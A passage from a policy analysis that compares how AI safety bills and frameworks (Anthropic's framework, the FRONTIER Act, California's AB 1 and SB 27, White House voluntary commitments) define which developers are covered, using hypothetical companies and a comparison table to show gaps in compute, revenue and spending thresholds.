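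A company might try to avoid these duties by dividing itself into affiliates. Suppose a parent company owns four laboratories that each spend $300 million, or $1.2 billion in total. The sample wording refers to "an individual or entity" and has no rule for adding affiliates' spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this tactic. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they operate as an integrated business, and banking law looks at who controls whom. They add that a deliberate split would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This reply is persuasive for a company that divides itself to avoid the law, but it is less clear what a court would do if one investor held 40% of each of two independent laboratories that had never been a single company.

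The fourth company is an integrator that buys access to other companies' models. The sample wording counts only money spent on developing or training models, so the integrator could spend $2 billion on scaffolds and inference without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss this case directly, but they expect frontier companies, or firms to which those companies delegate control, to build and control most widely deployed systems. Even if they are right, a system with only ten customers can be dangerous. A broader definition of spending would cover a rich integrator but still miss a small one that assembled the same system.

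### Combining tests with "and" or "or"

Most current proposals combine a test of company size with a test of model size. If a law joins the two tests with "and", the duties apply only to a company that meets both, whereas with "or", meeting either one is enough.

Suppose that 20 developers exceed a compute threshold, 15 exceed a spending threshold, and 10 exceed both. A law that joins the thresholds with "and" covers only those 10, while one that uses "or" covers 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. The 15 developers that exceed only one threshold might include a company with an unusually efficient dangerous model, or one that spends heavily on harmless software.

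### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic uses both words. In the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer has duties only if it builds models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In logical form, the test is:

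compute and (revenue or spending)

A developer can meet the size requirement through either spending or sales, so the rule covers a laboratory that spends heavily but has little to sell. It excludes small companies, whatever they build. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may later need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense.

The framework's duties extend beyond the models that meet the compute test. At least every six months, a developer would have to publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier models it uses internally. This approach resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The shorter statement in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models above 10^25 FLOP, leaving out a covered company's smaller models.

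In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

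His comparison shows that the compute test alone would cover many models behind the frontier. But a 10^26 threshold could miss models near the frontier, since McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that.

Anthropic's framework, however, applies only to developers that exceed a financial threshold as well as the compute threshold. A start-up with a model that took 3×10^25 FLOP, $80 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $200 million would exceed the compute threshold but neither of the financial ones, so it would have no duties. If the bill keeps this combined requirement, Sacks's objection is wrong about companies like this one, though it would be right if the bill used compute alone.

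The word "eventually" makes his objection stronger. If the start-up's AI revenue doubled every year, it would reach $640 million after three years. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation and asks a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, but the start-up would be covered by then unless the threshold rose much faster than prices. The chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices, so the compute test would exclude few companies with that much revenue. The number of companies the bill covered would then depend mostly on how many earned $500 million from AI, and there could be a lot of them, though they would no longer be small.

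### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the sponsors of a competing federal bill, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.
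- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Under a bill cosponsored by Scott Franklin, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. For very large developers, an organisation licensed by the government also assesses whether the precautions are adequate. Each tier includes all the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Franklin said that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups.

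The bill does this by requiring a developer to meet every test before it leaves the lowest tier. A laboratory could train a model with 3×10^26 operations and spend $4.5 billion over three years, yet stay in that tier because it had earned only $30 million. Revenue is a poor test for such a company, since a model can escape from its developer before it has earned anything.

The compute test creates a larger gap. A company whose largest model took 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, even if it spends $10 billion a year. The Commerce Department could not close this gap, because the bill allows it only to raise the thresholds. It would have to consider algorithmic improvements when setting them, although such improvements are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

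The definition of spending also includes security and evaluation. A frontier developer that had enough revenue and had spent $980 million on AI over three years would enter the large tier if it spent another $30 million protecting its models from theft. The effect is small, but a company near the threshold would have a reason to postpone the work.

Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, the bill counts affiliates together. However, it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might well ignore it, but legislators could correct it in a few words.

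Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider a law that used a model to identify the company and then regulated all of the company's risky activities. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. The outside assessment of very large developers includes their governance, but the safety framework must cover only "each frontier model". If one of these developers built the assembled system from small models, the framework would not have to mention it. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than SB 53's because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt.

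The table below applies four rules to five hypothetical companies. The fourth rule, invented to show the effect of "or", counts AI spending of any kind. All money amounts are annual.

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion on advanced AI | Anthropic: compute and (revenue or spending) | FRONTIER Act, large tier: compute and revenue and spending | 10^26 operations or $1 billion on any AI |
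|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm: 5×10^24 FLOP, $10 million revenue, $20 million spending | No | No | No | No |
| Laboratory without a product: 3×10^26 FLOP, $10 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient giant: 9×10^25 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion spending | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Integrator: trains nothing, $2 billion revenue, $1.2 billion on scaffolds and inference | No | No | No | Yes |
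| Carmaker: 10^24 FLOP, no AI revenue, $1.5 billion on driver-assistance software | No | No | No | Yes |

The rule with "or" covers both the integrator and the carmaker, even though the carmaker's software poses none of the risks these proposals address. None of the rules covers the small firm, because it is below every threshold.

Gaps in a federal trigger would matter more if Congress also overrode state law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. States might then be unable to regulate the efficient giant, even though the FRONTIER Act imposed no duties on it.

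### AB 1 and SB 27

California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on December 7, 2026. Both bills implement recommendations from the state's November report, and Mowshowitz writes that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories.

AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would revise SB 53 by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, placing outside evaluators inside companies and strengthening enforcement. SB 53's basic duties depend on compute alone, while its heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue. If AB 1 keeps that structure, companies above the revenue threshold would have the heavier duties for the first time if their largest training run falls between the old and new compute thresholds.

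A start-up with a model that took 2×10^25 FLOP to train would have only the basic duties, but it would have them no matter how little it earned. Sacks's worry about start-ups therefore applies more to this version of AB 1 than to Anthropic's framework, in which a company has no duties until it passes a financial test.

SB 27, by Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that a developer may use for AI research and development. It would also require minimum spending on safety and security and a delay before a company could use a new model for AI research. The government could go further and limit how fast or how far capabilities advance.

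A limit on the share of computing power used for research can apply only to a company, since no single model has a research budget. Whether a company meets the limit also depends on how much computing power it uses for other purposes. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units for research and the law caps the share at 50%. The developer could cut research to 50 units, or it could buy 20 more units to serve customers, which would lower the share to 60 out of 120 without slowing its research. A company with many paying users would find the second option easier than a laboratory without a product would.

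### Named companies and unpublished rules

Governments can also deal with particular companies instead of applying tests. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

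A list of names offers more certainty than any threshold, because a company such as Google can tell whether it is covered without counting operations or allocating salaries. The government can start at once, and it can include a chipmaker such as Nvidia without first finding a definition that fits both chipmakers and model developers. The commitments can also cover a company's safety staff and internal controls, which are not specific to any one model.

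A list of named companies leaves out every other company until someone adds it. Moonshot is not among the six, although its Kimi K3.1 Pro is skilled at hacking. The small firm with the efficient dangerous model is not on the list either, and officials may never have heard of the firm. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company can also refuse to join, and those that most need an audit may be the least willing to accept one.

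Naming companies can unfairly burden some and spare others. Two companies might sell equally capable models, but only the named one would have to pay for auditors. A company covered by a $1 billion spending threshold can dispute the calculation or spend less, but a company on a list without criteria has no fact to dispute. Officials could also add or omit a company for political reasons, and outsiders would have no standard to prove it by. The EU's power to designate models avoids some of these problems because the AI Act publishes the criteria and lets a provider ask for a reassessment.

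Developers have even less guidance if the government does not disclose the criteria. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote on October 13 that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. It was therefore unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Secrecy has one advantage, since a developer cannot design a model to stay just below a threshold it does not know. But it also removes the main benefit Kaplow found in rules, that people can learn in advance what the law requires. Developers still have to guess, even though officials have done the work of writing a rule. A developer could ask the government whether its own model needed a review, but could not check whether a rival with a similar model had received the same answer.
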